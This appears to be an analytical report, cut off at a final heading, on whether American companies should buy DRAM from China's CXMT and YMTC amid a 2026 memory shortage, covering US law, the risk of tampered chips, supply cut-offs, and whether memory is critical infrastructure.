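American companies short of DRAM have begun to consider buying from CXMT, the Chinese producer whose progress Washington is trying to slow. Apple asked the US government in June 2026 to clear the way for such purchases, and Dell and HP are evaluating CXMT's chips. Opponents call Chinese memory untrusted, which can mean that someone may have tampered with the chips, that Beijing or Washington may cut off the supply, or that a state-backed company may grow until it drives its rivals out of the market. These concerns need separate answers, because a sound chip can still come from a supplier that a trade dispute could suddenly cut off.

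### CXMT and YMTC

CXMT broke ground on its first fab in the city of Hefei in 2017, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Memory-Chip Challenger Faces A Test* (2026). Hefei funded it because private investors would not, Akhter writes in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (2026), an essay for the national security website War on the Rocks. Before CXMT went public, its main shareholders were investment vehicles linked to Hefei, the investment company of Anhui province and China's national chip fund. Alibaba and the chip designer GigaDevice held small stakes. South Korean prosecutors have accused several former Samsung employees of leaking technology to CXMT.

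CXMT lost $1.2 billion in 2024, before the shortage greatly improved its finances. It planned to raise about $4.2 billion by listing in Shanghai, according to AppleMagazine. The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list* reports that in August 2026 it passed Tencent to become China's most valuable listed company. 박 reports third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan (about $17 billion), seven times as much as a year earlier, and a gross margin of 89.5%. CXMT attributed the results to the shortage, higher prices, larger volumes and lower production costs.

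Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of NAND flash, has state backing, as does the DRAM maker CXMT. YMTC can do little to ease the DRAM shortage, but American lawmakers usually treat the two companies together.

### What US law forbids

No US rule stops an American company from buying standard chips from either company for its commercial products. Several rules restrict other dealings with them:

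| Rule | CXMT | YMTC | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1260H list | Since January 2025 | Since January 2024 | Pentagon contracts with the company |
| Entity List | Not listed | Since December 2022 | Exports to the company without a licence |
| Section 5949 | From 23 December 2027 | From 23 December 2027 | Federal purchases of electronics containing its chips |

The 1260H list covers companies that the Pentagon believes the Chinese military controls, or that contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations. In February 2026 the Pentagon published a notice removing CXMT and withdrew it the same day, according to *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. CSIS says that the notice also removed YMTC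 and that the Pentagon did not explain it. The June 2026 update to the list included both companies.

AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reported that CXMT filed suit on 28 August, calling the designation arbitrary and unsupported by evidence. Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting* reported that the company also argues its chips follow JEDEC's civilian standards. That may be true, but it wouldn't settle the case, because the legal test concerns the company's ties, and a standard chip works as well in a military computer as in a phone. No ruling had been reported by early December.

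Members of Congress have urged the Commerce Department to add CXMT to the Entity List since at least May 2025, when Senator Schumer's office (2025) released a letter calling this long overdue. Akhter writes that officials took CXMT off a draft list in 2024 and that the government's internal review has since approved listing it, but that the department has not published the decision. On 12 November 2026 Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to bar CXMT from the American market and deny it American technology, according to Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026). By then, a growing number of lawmakers were criticising Lutnick for leaving dozens of Chinese companies off the list, as Shepardson reported in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia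 CEO resignation* (2026). As of early December, there was no sign that the department had added CXMT.

An Entity listing would not meet Cotton's first demand, because it restricts what companies may send to CXMT but not what they may buy from it.

Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 restricts government purchases of chips from CXMT, YMTC and SMIC, but not private purchases. President Biden signed the act on 23 December 2022, and the ban starts five years later. The procurement rule that will put it into practice was still pending in August 2026, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that follows trade controls. The ban will also affect private buyers. Zuhair, in *The U.S. Moves Once Again to Ban Chinese Memory*, expects PC makers to find Chinese chips hard to use when government customers cannot accept them. A company that sells the same laptop to schools and federal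 agencies would have to build a separate version for the agencies or leave CXMT chips out of every unit.

### Apple's request and Washington's answer

Apple raised its MacBook and iPad prices in late June 2026 and blamed memory costs. Within days, the Financial Times reported that Apple was lobbying Washington about buying chips from CXMT (Constantin, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*, 2026). Apple did not need permission to buy them, but it wanted an assurance that the Commerce Department would not later add CXMT to the Entity List. By 8 July, Apple was reportedly testing CXMT's DRAM for devices sold in China (Constantin, *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips*, 2026).

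John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 14 July. They called for tighter restrictions on YMTC and a faster review of CXMT for the Entity List, a ban on American purchases of Chinese memory for certain uses, and joint action with South Korea, Japan and the European Union, according to the committee's summary, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026).

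The proposed ban covers use in AI systems, data centres, federal information technology and critical infrastructure. It would not cover ordinary iPhones, so it would not stop the purchases that prompted the letter. The lawmakers also wrote that every purchase "will directly subsidize" the Chinese military's development of memory technology. This is too strong, since the money would go to CXMT, and how much of it would help the military is disputed.

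A bipartisan group of senators also urged Apple to drop the plan, according to *Senators warn Apple off Chinese memory chips* (Stan, 2026). Lutnick answered on 14 August, telling The Wall Street Journal that "the Trump administration is not in favor of that". He had told Apple so "plainly".

His opposition has no legal force by itself. Stanciuc, in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (2026), explains that an American company can buy a standard part from CXMT or YMTC without a licence, but needs one to share product information with them, which it might have to do to order a customised part. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, told the Journal that "there isn't a lot of customization" in the memory Apple uses. The government has not granted the assurance Apple asked for or the listing the lawmakers asked for.

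Companies must decide for themselves whether to buy Chinese memory. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, a CSIS analysis published on 19 November, Williams (2026) describes American buyers of conventional DRAM as weighing short-term needs against longer-term considerations. In July, CSIS had reported that experts wanted substantially more cost-benefit analysis before anyone limited Chinese chips to products sold in China.

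### The case for limited purchases

*Should the US Buy from CXMT?*, from the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, makes the fullest argument for buying. It estimates that CXMT has capacity for 240,000 wafers a month of conventional DRAM and the three leading makers have 957,000 combined, so full access to CXMT would add about 25% to the supply open to American buyers. But it accepts that American buyers would get few of those chips, because CXMT already sells all it can make to Chinese customers such as Xiaomi, Lenovo and Alibaba Cloud.

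The main benefit would be bargaining power. A buyer that has tested CXMT's chips and approved them for its products could threaten to move orders there. ChinaTalk guesses that this could trim coming price increases by 5–15%. That looks optimistic for 2026, because Samsung knows that CXMT has no spare output. If Apple refuses its chips, Samsung can sell them to a cloud company. The threat would be stronger once CXMT's new fabs open, or if demand falls.

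Buying Chinese memory would not add to the world's supply unless the extra orders persuaded CXMT to expand production. If Apple used a million CXMT chips in phones for China, it could put a million Samsung or Micron chips into phones for other countries. But the Chinese companies that would have bought the CXMT chips would then need a million from someone else. Apple and perhaps its customers would gain, but the shortage would be the same size.

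Profitable American orders for conventional DRAM would probably not draw CXMT away from HBM, though ChinaTalk also suggests they might tempt it to put 15% of its capacity into HBM instead of 20%. Conventional DRAM already earns CXMT far more per wafer than HBM does at the company's current yields, and it is pursuing HBM anyway.

The argument about technology is stronger. ChinaTalk puts CXMT at least three process generations behind the leaders and expects export controls on chipmaking tools to hold it back more than Apple's money would help it. Apple's engineers would help CXMT meet Apple's requirements, but large Chinese phone and PC makers already push CXMT in the same way.

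ChinaTalk gives two different answers on how to limit purchases. It opens by recommending CXMT chips only in products for the Chinese market, but ends by preferring to let American companies buy now and "slam the door later". The second policy would probably fail because few companies would spend months qualifying a supplier that their own government had promised to ban. Apple asked for an assurance because it feared such a ban.

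### Could someone tamper with a memory chip?

A DRAM chip has few ways to do harm on its own. It runs no programs, has no internet connection and responds only to commands from the processor, so it could not send a user's messages to Beijing. But nearly everything the processor works on passes through it, including passwords and encryption keys. A malicious designer could add a small circuit that, when a rare pattern arrives, changes certain data, such as the record of which parts of memory a program may use. An attacker who had already got an ordinary app onto a phone could then have the app write that pattern and take control of the phone. A cruder circuit could make the chip fail.

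Encryption makes precise attacks harder. Many server processors can encrypt data before sending it to memory, so the chip could not recognise the pattern. Apple similarly protects the memory of the Secure Enclave, the part of an iPhone that guards keys. Encryption does not prevent a chip from failing or corrupting data at random. A finished flash drive is a bigger worry than a DRAM chip because it contains a controller that runs its own software. However, a buyer of YMTC's flash can pair it with another company's controller.

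Ordinary testing shows whether a chip works at the right speed and temperature. It cannot prove that nothing is hidden. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, and trying a billion a second would take some 585 years. Specialists can instead strip a chip down layer by layer and compare its circuits with the design under an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample:

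chance of finding a tampered chip = 1 − (1 − share tampered with)ⁿ

Here n is the number of chips examined. If 1% of the chips in a large delivery are bad, examining 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming the specialists recognise a bad chip when they examine it. If only one chip in 100,000 is bad, because the attacker has only a few targets, examining 300 gives a 0.3% chance.

Sobolik, of the Hudson Institute think tank, argues that CXMT and YMTC pose espionage risks to American defence supply chains. No case of either company shipping a tampered chip has been publicly documented. Avoiding their chips in weapons systems is still sensible, because testing cannot rule out tampering and other suppliers exist. Spies can get into an ordinary phone much more easily through software flaws.

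### Who could cut off the supply?

An American buyer could lose its supply of Chinese memory without a formal embargo if Chinese officials asked CXMT to put local customers first when supply is tight. TechRadar's *SSD expert shares some worrying truths about Chinese chip makers* quotes Nelson Duann of Silicon Motion, a Taiwanese maker of controllers for flash drives, who says that China's memory makers receive government support and so have "a responsibility to help maintain the health of the local market". Zafar, in *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse* (2026), also expects Chinese phone makers to get CXMT's chips first.

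Washington could cut off a buyer's supply of CXMT memory by banning purchases, or more slowly by adding CXMT to the Entity List, which could deprive its fabs of foreign tools, parts and maintenance. JHICC's new fab largely stopped work after the company was listed, but SMIC and YMTC have kept operating and growing since their listings. In 2022, Apple shelved a plan to buy flash from YMTC as the United States tightened restrictions on that company.

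This risk depends on how much the buyer takes from CXMT, how much stock the buyer holds and who else could supply it, none of which can be learned by testing a chip. Because DRAM is standardised, Apple could fit another supplier's chip without much redesign, but in a shortage that supplier may have none to sell. A company that moved orders to CXMT would also give up volume at Samsung, SK hynix or Micron, and by the time it wanted that volume back, the supplier might have promised it to another customer for five years.

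Akhter worries that such dependence builds up gradually. According to a book he cites, Apple was investing $55 billion a year in its Chinese supply chain by 2015. He also lists concessions Apple later made to Beijing, including moving mainland users' iCloud data to a state-owned operator in 2018. Those examples mostly reflect Beijing's power over assembly and market access, which Apple would face whether or not it bought memory from CXMT, but buying it would give Beijing another supply it could cut off.

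### Could CXMT drive its rivals out?

Akhter makes the strongest case against buying Chinese memory. He argues that CXMT could survive a slump like those that bankrupted Qimonda and Elpida because the state would cover its losses. It could keep building while commercial rivals cut back, and its market share would grow with each slump. He thinks Apple's approval would speed this up, because a successful test would show other customers that CXMT's chips are good enough. He quotes Citi analysts, who called Apple's interest "a strong validation of CXMT's product reliability". He wants CXMT added to the Entity List and more fabs built in allied countries.

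Akhter discloses that he is a data-centre regulatory lawyer at Microsoft and writes in a personal capacity. He notes that Microsoft would benefit from more allied production, but that excluding CXMT keeps out a low-cost supplier. Microsoft's interest is therefore little reason to doubt the argument for exclusion.

Fear of this kind of dependence extends beyond the United States. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, expects CXMT and YMTC to gain ground if governments do not intervene, and notes that Europe's chip subsidies go mainly to chips other than memory.

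CXMT's gross margin counts against the claim that it is undercutting rivals now. American antitrust law treats low prices as predatory only if they are below cost and the seller can expect to recover its losses later. CXMT spends 10.5 yuan on making chips for every 100 yuan of sales, which gives it a gross margin of 89.5%, compared with Micron's recent 87%. Suppose CXMT undercut Micron by 20%, charging $80 for the equivalent of a product that Micron makes for $13 and sells for $100. To earn its current margin, CXMT would have to make that product for $8.40, or 35% less than Micron. That seems unlikely for a company using older processes, so CXMT probably charges about as much as buyers will pay. The comparison is imperfect, because the two companies sell different products, and cheap state loans and subsidised buildings could make CXMT's costs look lower than they are.

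The margin is weaker evidence about the next slump, and in one respect it makes Akhter's scenario more plausible. Suppose world DRAM revenue fell back to $27 billion a quarter, its level in early 2025, and CXMT took 10% of that revenue while selling at 30% below cost. CXMT would lose about $4.6 billion a year. It made a profit of 33 billion yuan, or roughly $4.7 billion, in the first quarter of 2026 alone, so it could pay for a year of such a price war without state support.

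But CXMT's rivals have also become much richer. SK hynix's operating profit in the third quarter was $62 billion, so it is in a far better position than Elpida ever was. Akhter's claim that CXMT "will dictate the pricing floor" also depends on how far CXMT expands. If it doubled its output, world supply would rise by about 9%. Prices would fall by about 5% if buyers respond to price as much as older research suggests, or by about 25% if they respond as little as they seem to have during the shortage. A 25% fall would hurt every producer, but it would not bankrupt any of them, because prices have more than tripled.

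CXMT's 2024 loss is also ambiguous, and does not show that it deliberately sold below cost. It lost money while memory prices were rising and kept expanding when a private company might have stopped, but it was also ramping up new fabs, which are expensive at first.

Akhter also weakens his case against Apple by noting that Chinese customers have already taken all of CXMT's output. If so, selling to Apple would bring CXMT little extra money during the shortage. Apple's orders would matter more once it ends, when CXMT might otherwise struggle to fill its fabs.

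### Would "sold only in China" solve the problem?

Apple's proposed limit works best against tampering. It would keep CXMT chips out of all federal purchases and most American phones, the exceptions being devices that travellers bring in or dealers resell. Chinese users would bear the remaining risk, and Beijing can already legally obtain much of their data.

The limit caps the damage from a cut-off but doesn't make a cut-off less likely. Suppose a company sells a fifth of its phones in China and uses CXMT memory in half of those. If either government stopped the supply, the company would lack memory for 10% of its phones. It could divert chips from other markets, but that would spread the shortage to buyers there. If the company used CXMT memory in all the phones it sells in China, its exposure would rise to 20%.

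The limit does almost nothing to slow the growth of a state-backed rival. CXMT earns the same from a chip whether the phone is sold in China or the United States, and qualifying the chip for one market largely qualifies it for the other. A cap on the share of its memory that a company may buy from CXMT, or an end date agreed in advance, would address this risk more directly. Even a complete American boycott would leave CXMT with its Chinese customers and its profits from the shortage, so restrictions on the chipmaking tools it can buy will probably affect its growth more than Apple's purchasing decisions will.

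## Is memory production critical infrastructure?

In US law, critical infrastructure means systems and assets whose loss would severely harm the country, such as power grids and water supplies. Memory fabs fit this definition poorly, because a hospital's computers keep running on the day a fab stops. Memory is better described as a critical input, something that infrastructure needs for repairs and growth. Governments often have good reason to secure inputs as well as infrastructure. Whether they should act on memory depends on who would be harmed if supply failed, how soon, and whether companies would prepare without help.

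### What US law covers

The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, enacted in 2001, defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The federal government applies this definition to 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services and facilities, healthcare, information technology, nuclear reactors and materials, transport, and water. None is specifically for chips, but the information technology sector includes hardware makers and the defence industrial base includes military suppliers, so Micron's American fabs could count under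 either.

Critical infrastructure status would do little for the supply of DRAM. It mainly brings federal help with assessing risks and sharing information about threats, and it does not require anyone to build a fab. It also does not apply in South Korea or Taiwan, where most DRAM comes from.

Adding more industries also has a drawback. In 1996 a presidential order named eight critical infrastructures, half as many as today. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructures* traces how the definition and the list of examples broadened. An issue brief from Auburn (2025) argues that this growth has made it harder to set priorities and so made it less useful to call anything critical.

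The government has tried to restore some priorities with a narrower category, "systemically important entities". The category covers infrastructure whose failure could cause "nationally significant and cascading" harm, according to the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* from CISA, the federal agency that coordinates infrastructure protection. This test suits memory better than a list of sectors, because it depends on how far a failure would spread. A long stoppage at a large memory producer would affect many industries, though over months instead of hours.

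Policy can also aim to keep a service running whatever happens to any one asset. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes such "function-centric" policies as trying to make each component less critical, for example by building in redundancy. The US government cannot guard a memory fab in Korea, but it can take this approach at home, perhaps by helping a telephone company qualify a second DRAM supplier.

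### Critical inputs and strategic industries

A shortage of a critical input causes harm once stocks run out and the systems that depend on it need repair or expansion. For example, a utility can run its power grid for years without buying a large transformer, but if it loses several in a storm, it needs replacements quickly. Conventional DRAM is similar. The Commerce Department treated chips this way when it studied older types in supply chains that support critical infrastructure (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Publishes Assessment on the Use of Mature-Node Chips*, 2024).

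A strategic industry gives a country an advantage over others. A country that loses one may become poorer or militarily weaker than its rivals, even if every hospital and power station keeps working. HBM is strategic for the United States because it allows American companies to build more AI accelerators than Chinese companies can. It is strategic for South Korea because it brings the country a lot of money and influence.

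DRAM can matter both for essential services and for national strategy, but the two roles support different policies. A country can rely on imports to supply its hospitals if those imports are dependable, but it needs its own producers to gain the strategic advantages of a memory industry, even when foreign chips are cheap and plentiful. Politicians who call memory "critical" often use arguments about essential services to support an industry they want for strategic reasons.

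### How South Korea, Japan and the EU classify memory

| Place | Laws on essential services | How the law treats memory or chips |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Protect "national important facilities", including major industrial plants | As a strategic technology, with controls on exports and foreign takeovers |
| Japan | Cover services such as electricity, telecoms and finance | As a critical product whose supply the state should secure |
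| European Union | Cover 11 sectors, including energy, health and digital infrastructure | As an input that critical sectors need, with cybersecurity duties for larger chipmakers |

South Korea puts the most weight on keeping its technological advantage. Under a 2006 law against leaks of industrial technology, companies need government approval to export "national core technologies" developed with state funding and must report exports of other national core technologies. DRAM technology is on the list of core technologies. A 2022 law added "national high-tech strategic technologies", which include the design and manufacture of DRAM at 16 nanometres or below. Both laws protect knowledge more than the supply of chips. The law on important facilities is closer to the American idea of critical infrastructure, because it covers sites whose destruction or paralysis would seriously affect national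 security and people's lives. A large memory fab could meet that description.

Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 separates inputs from infrastructure more clearly than US law. One part covers infrastructure services, whose operators must let the government screen important equipment before they install it. Another covers "specified critical products", which people or the economy depend on and for which Japan relies, or may come to rely, too heavily on foreign supply. The government designated semiconductors as specified critical products in December 2022.

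The EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities does not list chipmaking among its 11 sectors. A companion directive on cybersecurity covers makers of electronic products, but in its second tier, "other critical sectors". The European Chips Act of 2023 treats chips as an input to critical sectors. In a supply crisis, the European Commission can require certain fabs in the EU to prioritize orders for those sectors. Europe makes very little DRAM, so this power would currently do little to relieve a memory shortage.

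### The Pentagon's warning of 1987

American officials worried about foreign DRAM long before the AI boom. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1987), which advises the Pentagon, spent about ten months studying the military's dependence on foreign chips and heard some 50 expert witnesses.

The task force reasoned that American forces relied on better technology to beat larger armies, and that electronics improved weapons more than any other technology. To lead in electronics, the country had to lead in semiconductors. That required high-volume production, which only the commercial market was large enough to support. American companies were losing this market to Japan, so the armed forces would soon depend on foreign sources for the most advanced chips. The task force considered this dependence unacceptable.

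DRAM was central to the argument because the task force thought it was the hardest chip to make competitively. Makers of processors and other chips used techniques developed for DRAM, so the task force expected production of those chips to move abroad after DRAM production did. In little more than a decade, the share of the DRAM market held by American companies that sold chips to others had fallen from almost 100% to less than 5%. These figures excluded IBM and AT&T, which made chips for their own products and sold few to defence contractors.

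The Pentagon could not rescue the industry by buying chips, because it accounted for less than 10% of the world market by value and about 3% by quantity. The task force therefore proposed a manufacturing institute, with $200 million a year from the Pentagon for five years, and suggested that the institute develop production methods for a 64-megabit DRAM. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our Endangered Industrial Base* supported the task force's warning. The military analyst McCarten, in *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, agreed about the danger but argued that the Pentagon was the wrong organisation to save a commercial industry.

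The US government funded a consortium, Sematech, at about half the proposed rate, and it worked mainly on manufacturing methods and tools. American companies regained the lead in chip sales in the early 1990s through processors and other products that depended on good design, while Japanese companies lost the DRAM market to Korean ones. The task force was therefore wrong to expect that losing DRAM would end the US lead in chip design. It was more accurate about manufacturing, since TSMC now makes most advanced processors in Taiwan.

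For years afterwards, American trade officials worried more about low DRAM prices than about shortages. They investigated alleged dumping of Taiwanese DRAM in 1998 without imposing duties, and kept the duties on Hynix's chips until 2008, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). Such duties help domestic producers but raise memory prices for buyers.

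The task force's most useful idea today is its test for when imports are dangerous. It said that buying foreign chips for defence was "not a critical problem" if the United States could replace them with domestic ones in time. Most DRAM fails this test in 2026 because new fabs take years to build, though some older types that Micron makes in Virginia may pass.

### The finding of January 2026

On 14 January 2026 President Trump declared that semiconductor imports threatened to impair national security. He acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports after the Commerce Department has found such a threat. The department had opened its investigation on 1 April 2025 and sent him its report on 22 December.

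*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation in the Federal Register, summarises a report in which the Secretary of Commerce found that semiconductors are essential to each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. He also found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs, and that a disruption could strain its industry and armed forces.

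A law-firm summary in the National Law Review merges these separate findings into a claim that every sector relies on foreign chips. The claim is probably true to some degree, but the proclamation gives no figures for any sector, and a sector that needs chips does not necessarily need imported ones.

Memory is also absent from the findings. The examples include telecommunications networks, smartphones and medical imaging, which all use DRAM, but also power converters and pacemakers, which mainly use other kinds of chip. So the finding shows that the sectors need semiconductors, but not how much a DRAM shortage would harm each one. The figure on domestic production is probably far too favourable for memory. If the United States uses a quarter of the world's DRAM and makes less than 1% of it, its fabs supply less than 4% of what it needs.

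The Commerce Department does not appear to have published the report. The law requires it to publish the parts that are neither classified nor commercially confidential but sets no deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026). When Senator Peters introduced a bill in May to require prompt publication, his office said the administration had released no summary of any completed Section 232 investigation (Office of Senator Gary Peters, *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Transparency of Trump Tariffs*). The department's list of cases, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 232 Investigations*, includes one opened on 29 June 2026 but gives only a start date for the semiconductor investigation.

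Commerce could take a long time to publish the semiconductor report. Congress passed a law in December 2019 requiring a report on car imports to be published within 30 days, but it came out only in 2021, under the next president. Until the semiconductor report is published, outsiders cannot check whether its investigators examined memory at all.

The finding also carries less weight because such findings have become common. Between 1962 and 1995 the government found a threat in eight of 24 investigations or related actions, seven of them about petroleum. The second Trump administration found a threat in all nine investigations it had concluded by September 2026. It may have picked nine genuine threats to investigate, but the legal standard is also loose. Section 232 does not define national security, and it requires officials to recognise that economic welfare is closely related to national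 security. Officials can therefore treat damage to an industry as a security threat even if no hospital or army is in danger.

Trump's remedy is also hard to reconcile with a fear of shortages. He put a 25% tariff on certain accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H200, but exempted imports for American data centres and most other domestic uses. He also asked for an update on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July. Stan (2026) reports in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the government had not published one by late August. However, the proclamation only required the Secretary to report to the president.

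### The argument for government action

Neither the 1987 report nor the 2026 proclamation sets out a complete case for government action on memory. Such a case needs four premises:

1. Defence, essential services and AI computing depend on memory and have no quick substitute for it.
2. The supply can fail, or someone can withhold it.
3. Companies will not pay for enough spare capacity, because much of the benefit would go to others.
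4. Government action would reduce the risk by more than it costs.

**Dependence.** All these users depend on DRAM, which neither SRAM nor flash can replace. They can reduce how much they need by compressing AI models or postponing new services. A shortage would hurt some users sooner than others, since a carmaker needs new chips every day while a water company may need a few modules a year.

The pandemic chip shortage is the usual example of the harm a shortage can do. The Defense Science Board's *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority* later noted that carmakers were still suffering from it. The shortage did serious economic damage, but it mostly involved microcontrollers and other older chips, and cars already on the road kept running. It is better evidence that manufacturers depend on a steady supply of chips than that essential services do.

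The world has lost little DRAM to accidents and strikes, but it could lose several months of output in a war in Korea. South Korea is unlikely to deliberately withhold DRAM from the United States.

American institutions could interrupt the supply too. *As Trump pushes chips onshore, Netlist's ITC memory bid could keep Samsung* (Hsiao, July 2026) reported that the US International Trade Commission had opened an investigation that could block imports of DDR5 server memory and HBM. Netlist, a small Californian company, claims that the products infringe its patents. The commission has to consider the public interest before it blocks imports, and the president can overrule it, so a complete ban during a shortage seems unlikely.

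**Too little spare capacity.** Consider a spare fab that costs $4 billion a year to own and keep up to date. Suppose that a major disruption would let it earn its owner an extra $40 billion and save everyone else $200 billion in lost production and services. It is worth building if:

yearly chance of disruption × benefit in a disruption > yearly cost

The owner would break even if the chance of disruption were 10% a year (4 ÷ 40). If everyone's benefits are counted, the fab would be worth building at a chance of only 1.7% (4 ÷ 240). At probabilities between those two, a profit-seeking company would not build the fab, even though society as a whole would benefit. These figures are invented, but there is a real gap as long as the owner cannot charge everyone who benefits. Large producers have even less reason to build, because extra output lowers prices.

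There is some historical support for this. After a DRAM shortage in 1988, seven American companies, including IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Intel, planned a joint producer, U.S. Memories, to reduce their dependence on Japan. By early 1990 prices had fallen, too few computer makers were willing to invest, and the founders gave up. The computer makers had wanted a domestic supplier during the shortage but would not pay for one once chips were cheap again, though they may also have doubted that the venture could compete.

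In 2026, buyers are paying a lot for security of supply through long-term agreements. These help producers finance new fabs, but each customer mainly gets priority over other buyers. The agreements do not provide a spare fab in case of an earthquake, and no producer would keep one idle at current prices.

Some buyers already bear most of the cost of running out. A carmaker, for example, loses sales if a chip is missing, so it has a strong reason to keep a stock. If it doesn't, poor planning is a more likely explanation than the fact that others would share the benefit. The premise is strongest for services such as telephone networks and hospitals, where an interruption harms many people who have no say in how much memory the operator keeps. It therefore supports action for particular users better than action for the whole DRAM market.

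A government programme is worthwhile only if its expected benefits exceed its costs. If a programme costs $4 billion a year and would avoid $200 billion of losses in a disruption, the chance of disruption has to be at least 2% a year to justify the cost. If the programme has only a 50% chance of working when needed, that chance has to be at least 4%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of war in Korea or Taiwan, so reasonable people can agree on the costs and still disagree about whether the programme is worthwhile.

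Government intervention can also worsen a shortage. SEMI, a trade association of companies that supply and run fabs, warned the Trump administration that interfering with memory prices or production capacity could do so (Wang, *SEMI warns Trump admin against meddling in memory market*, 2026). The industry profits from high prices, but its warning about price controls is sound. If the government forced prices down, buyers would want more DRAM and producers would have less reason to make it, so more customers would go without.

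The warning is much weaker against narrower measures. Deutscher's *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (2026) describes the industry in its headline as opposing "broad" interventions. A requirement for hospitals to keep spare modules, for example, would hardly affect a producer's decision to build a fab, so the warning has to be judged separately for each policy.

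### Installed memory keeps working

The most important objection to treating memory as infrastructure is that users keep it, whereas they consume electricity and fuel continuously. Computers already in use keep their memory when a fab stops, but a failed power station's customers lose power unless another source replaces it at once. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*, from the technology think tank ITIF, calls semiconductors the "electricity" of the digital economy. The comparison captures how widely industry uses them but exaggerates how quickly users would feel a stoppage.

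Memory wears out slowly. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 72 interruptions from faulty HBM in 54 days. At that rate, it would have lost about 3% of those GPUs in a year even if every fault had permanently destroyed one. Conventional modules are easier to replace than HBM, and an operator can take spares from computers it no longer needs.

The usual reply is that AI depends on growth. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI computing capacity, plans to double it in a year, and normally retires a fifth of its machines each year. It needs 120 new units: 20 as replacements and 100 for growth. If each unit needs the same amount of memory, an interruption would have these effects:

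| Supply of new memory | Capacity after one year | Delay to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 | None |
| 20% lower for 13 weeks | 194 | 2 weeks |
| 50% lower for the year | 140 | 6 months |
| None for the year, with old machines kept and 3% failing | 97 | 12–13 months |
| None for the year, with old machines retired as planned | 80 | 16 months |

The delay is how much earlier the country would have reached that capacity with steady doubling. A 20% shortfall in electricity for 13 weeks would force a country to cut its consumption by a fifth for those weeks, whereas with the same shortfall in memory, its AI capacity would still grow by 94% over the year. Even after a year without new memory, the country would have nearly all its present capacity if it kept old machines running.

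For most AI services, a stoppage in memory production means slower progress and higher prices. That can be very expensive, and a company that borrowed to build a data centre could fail while waiting for memory, but the stoppage would not by itself put anyone's life at risk. In an emergency, a government could also move existing computing power from entertainment or advertising to hospitals, though it could not reallocate memory that does not yet exist.

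Whether the delay would end the United States' lead over China depends on who else loses supply. At Epoch AI's estimated 2026 production rates, Huawei would need about 26 years to make as much computing power as NVIDIA makes in one. NVIDIA sells to many countries, so this is not a direct comparison of the United States and China, but it suggests a stoppage of a few months would not reverse their positions. A lasting loss of HBM would be far more serious, because the gap could shrink every year.

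A shortage of new memory can be dangerous. A war uses up missiles and drones, and each replacement needs new chips. If an attack or flood destroys a data centre, replacing its hardware becomes urgent. A country could also come to rely on expanding its AI capacity to defend its networks against attackers who are expanding theirs, and it would be less safe if a shortage stopped that expansion. These cases justify keeping stocks of memory for repair and defence, but they involve much less memory than the planned growth of commercial AI.

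### Defence is a small customer

The armed forces should be able to obtain memory even in a severe shortage because they need so little of it. Their share of the chip market is almost certainly smaller than it was in 1987, since commercial computing has grown so much faster than military spending. If the US armed forces and their contractors used as much as 1% of the world's DRAM, it would cost about $6.8 billion at 2026 prices. Paying double would add the same amount again, which is less than 1% of a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. The government can also give military orders legal priority over civilian ones.

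The 1987 task force drew the opposite conclusion from the military's small share. It feared that such a small customer could not sustain a domestic industry, however much it needed one. Both points can be true, because a rich customer can outbid others for existing chips but cannot easily persuade a producer to keep making an old type that nobody else buys. Contractors often face this problem because many weapons stay in service for decades.

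Supply is easier to secure for the military because it needs few chips. Contractors can buy enough of a discontinued chip to last for years, provided they get enough warning before production ends and estimate their needs correctly. Washington can enforce legal priority at Micron's plants in the United States, but not at Samsung's in South Korea. The military therefore needs assured access to a small quantity of specific chips, which is a much weaker reason to support a large domestic DRAM industry than one might expect from the size of the shortage.

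### Most of the supply comes from friendly countries

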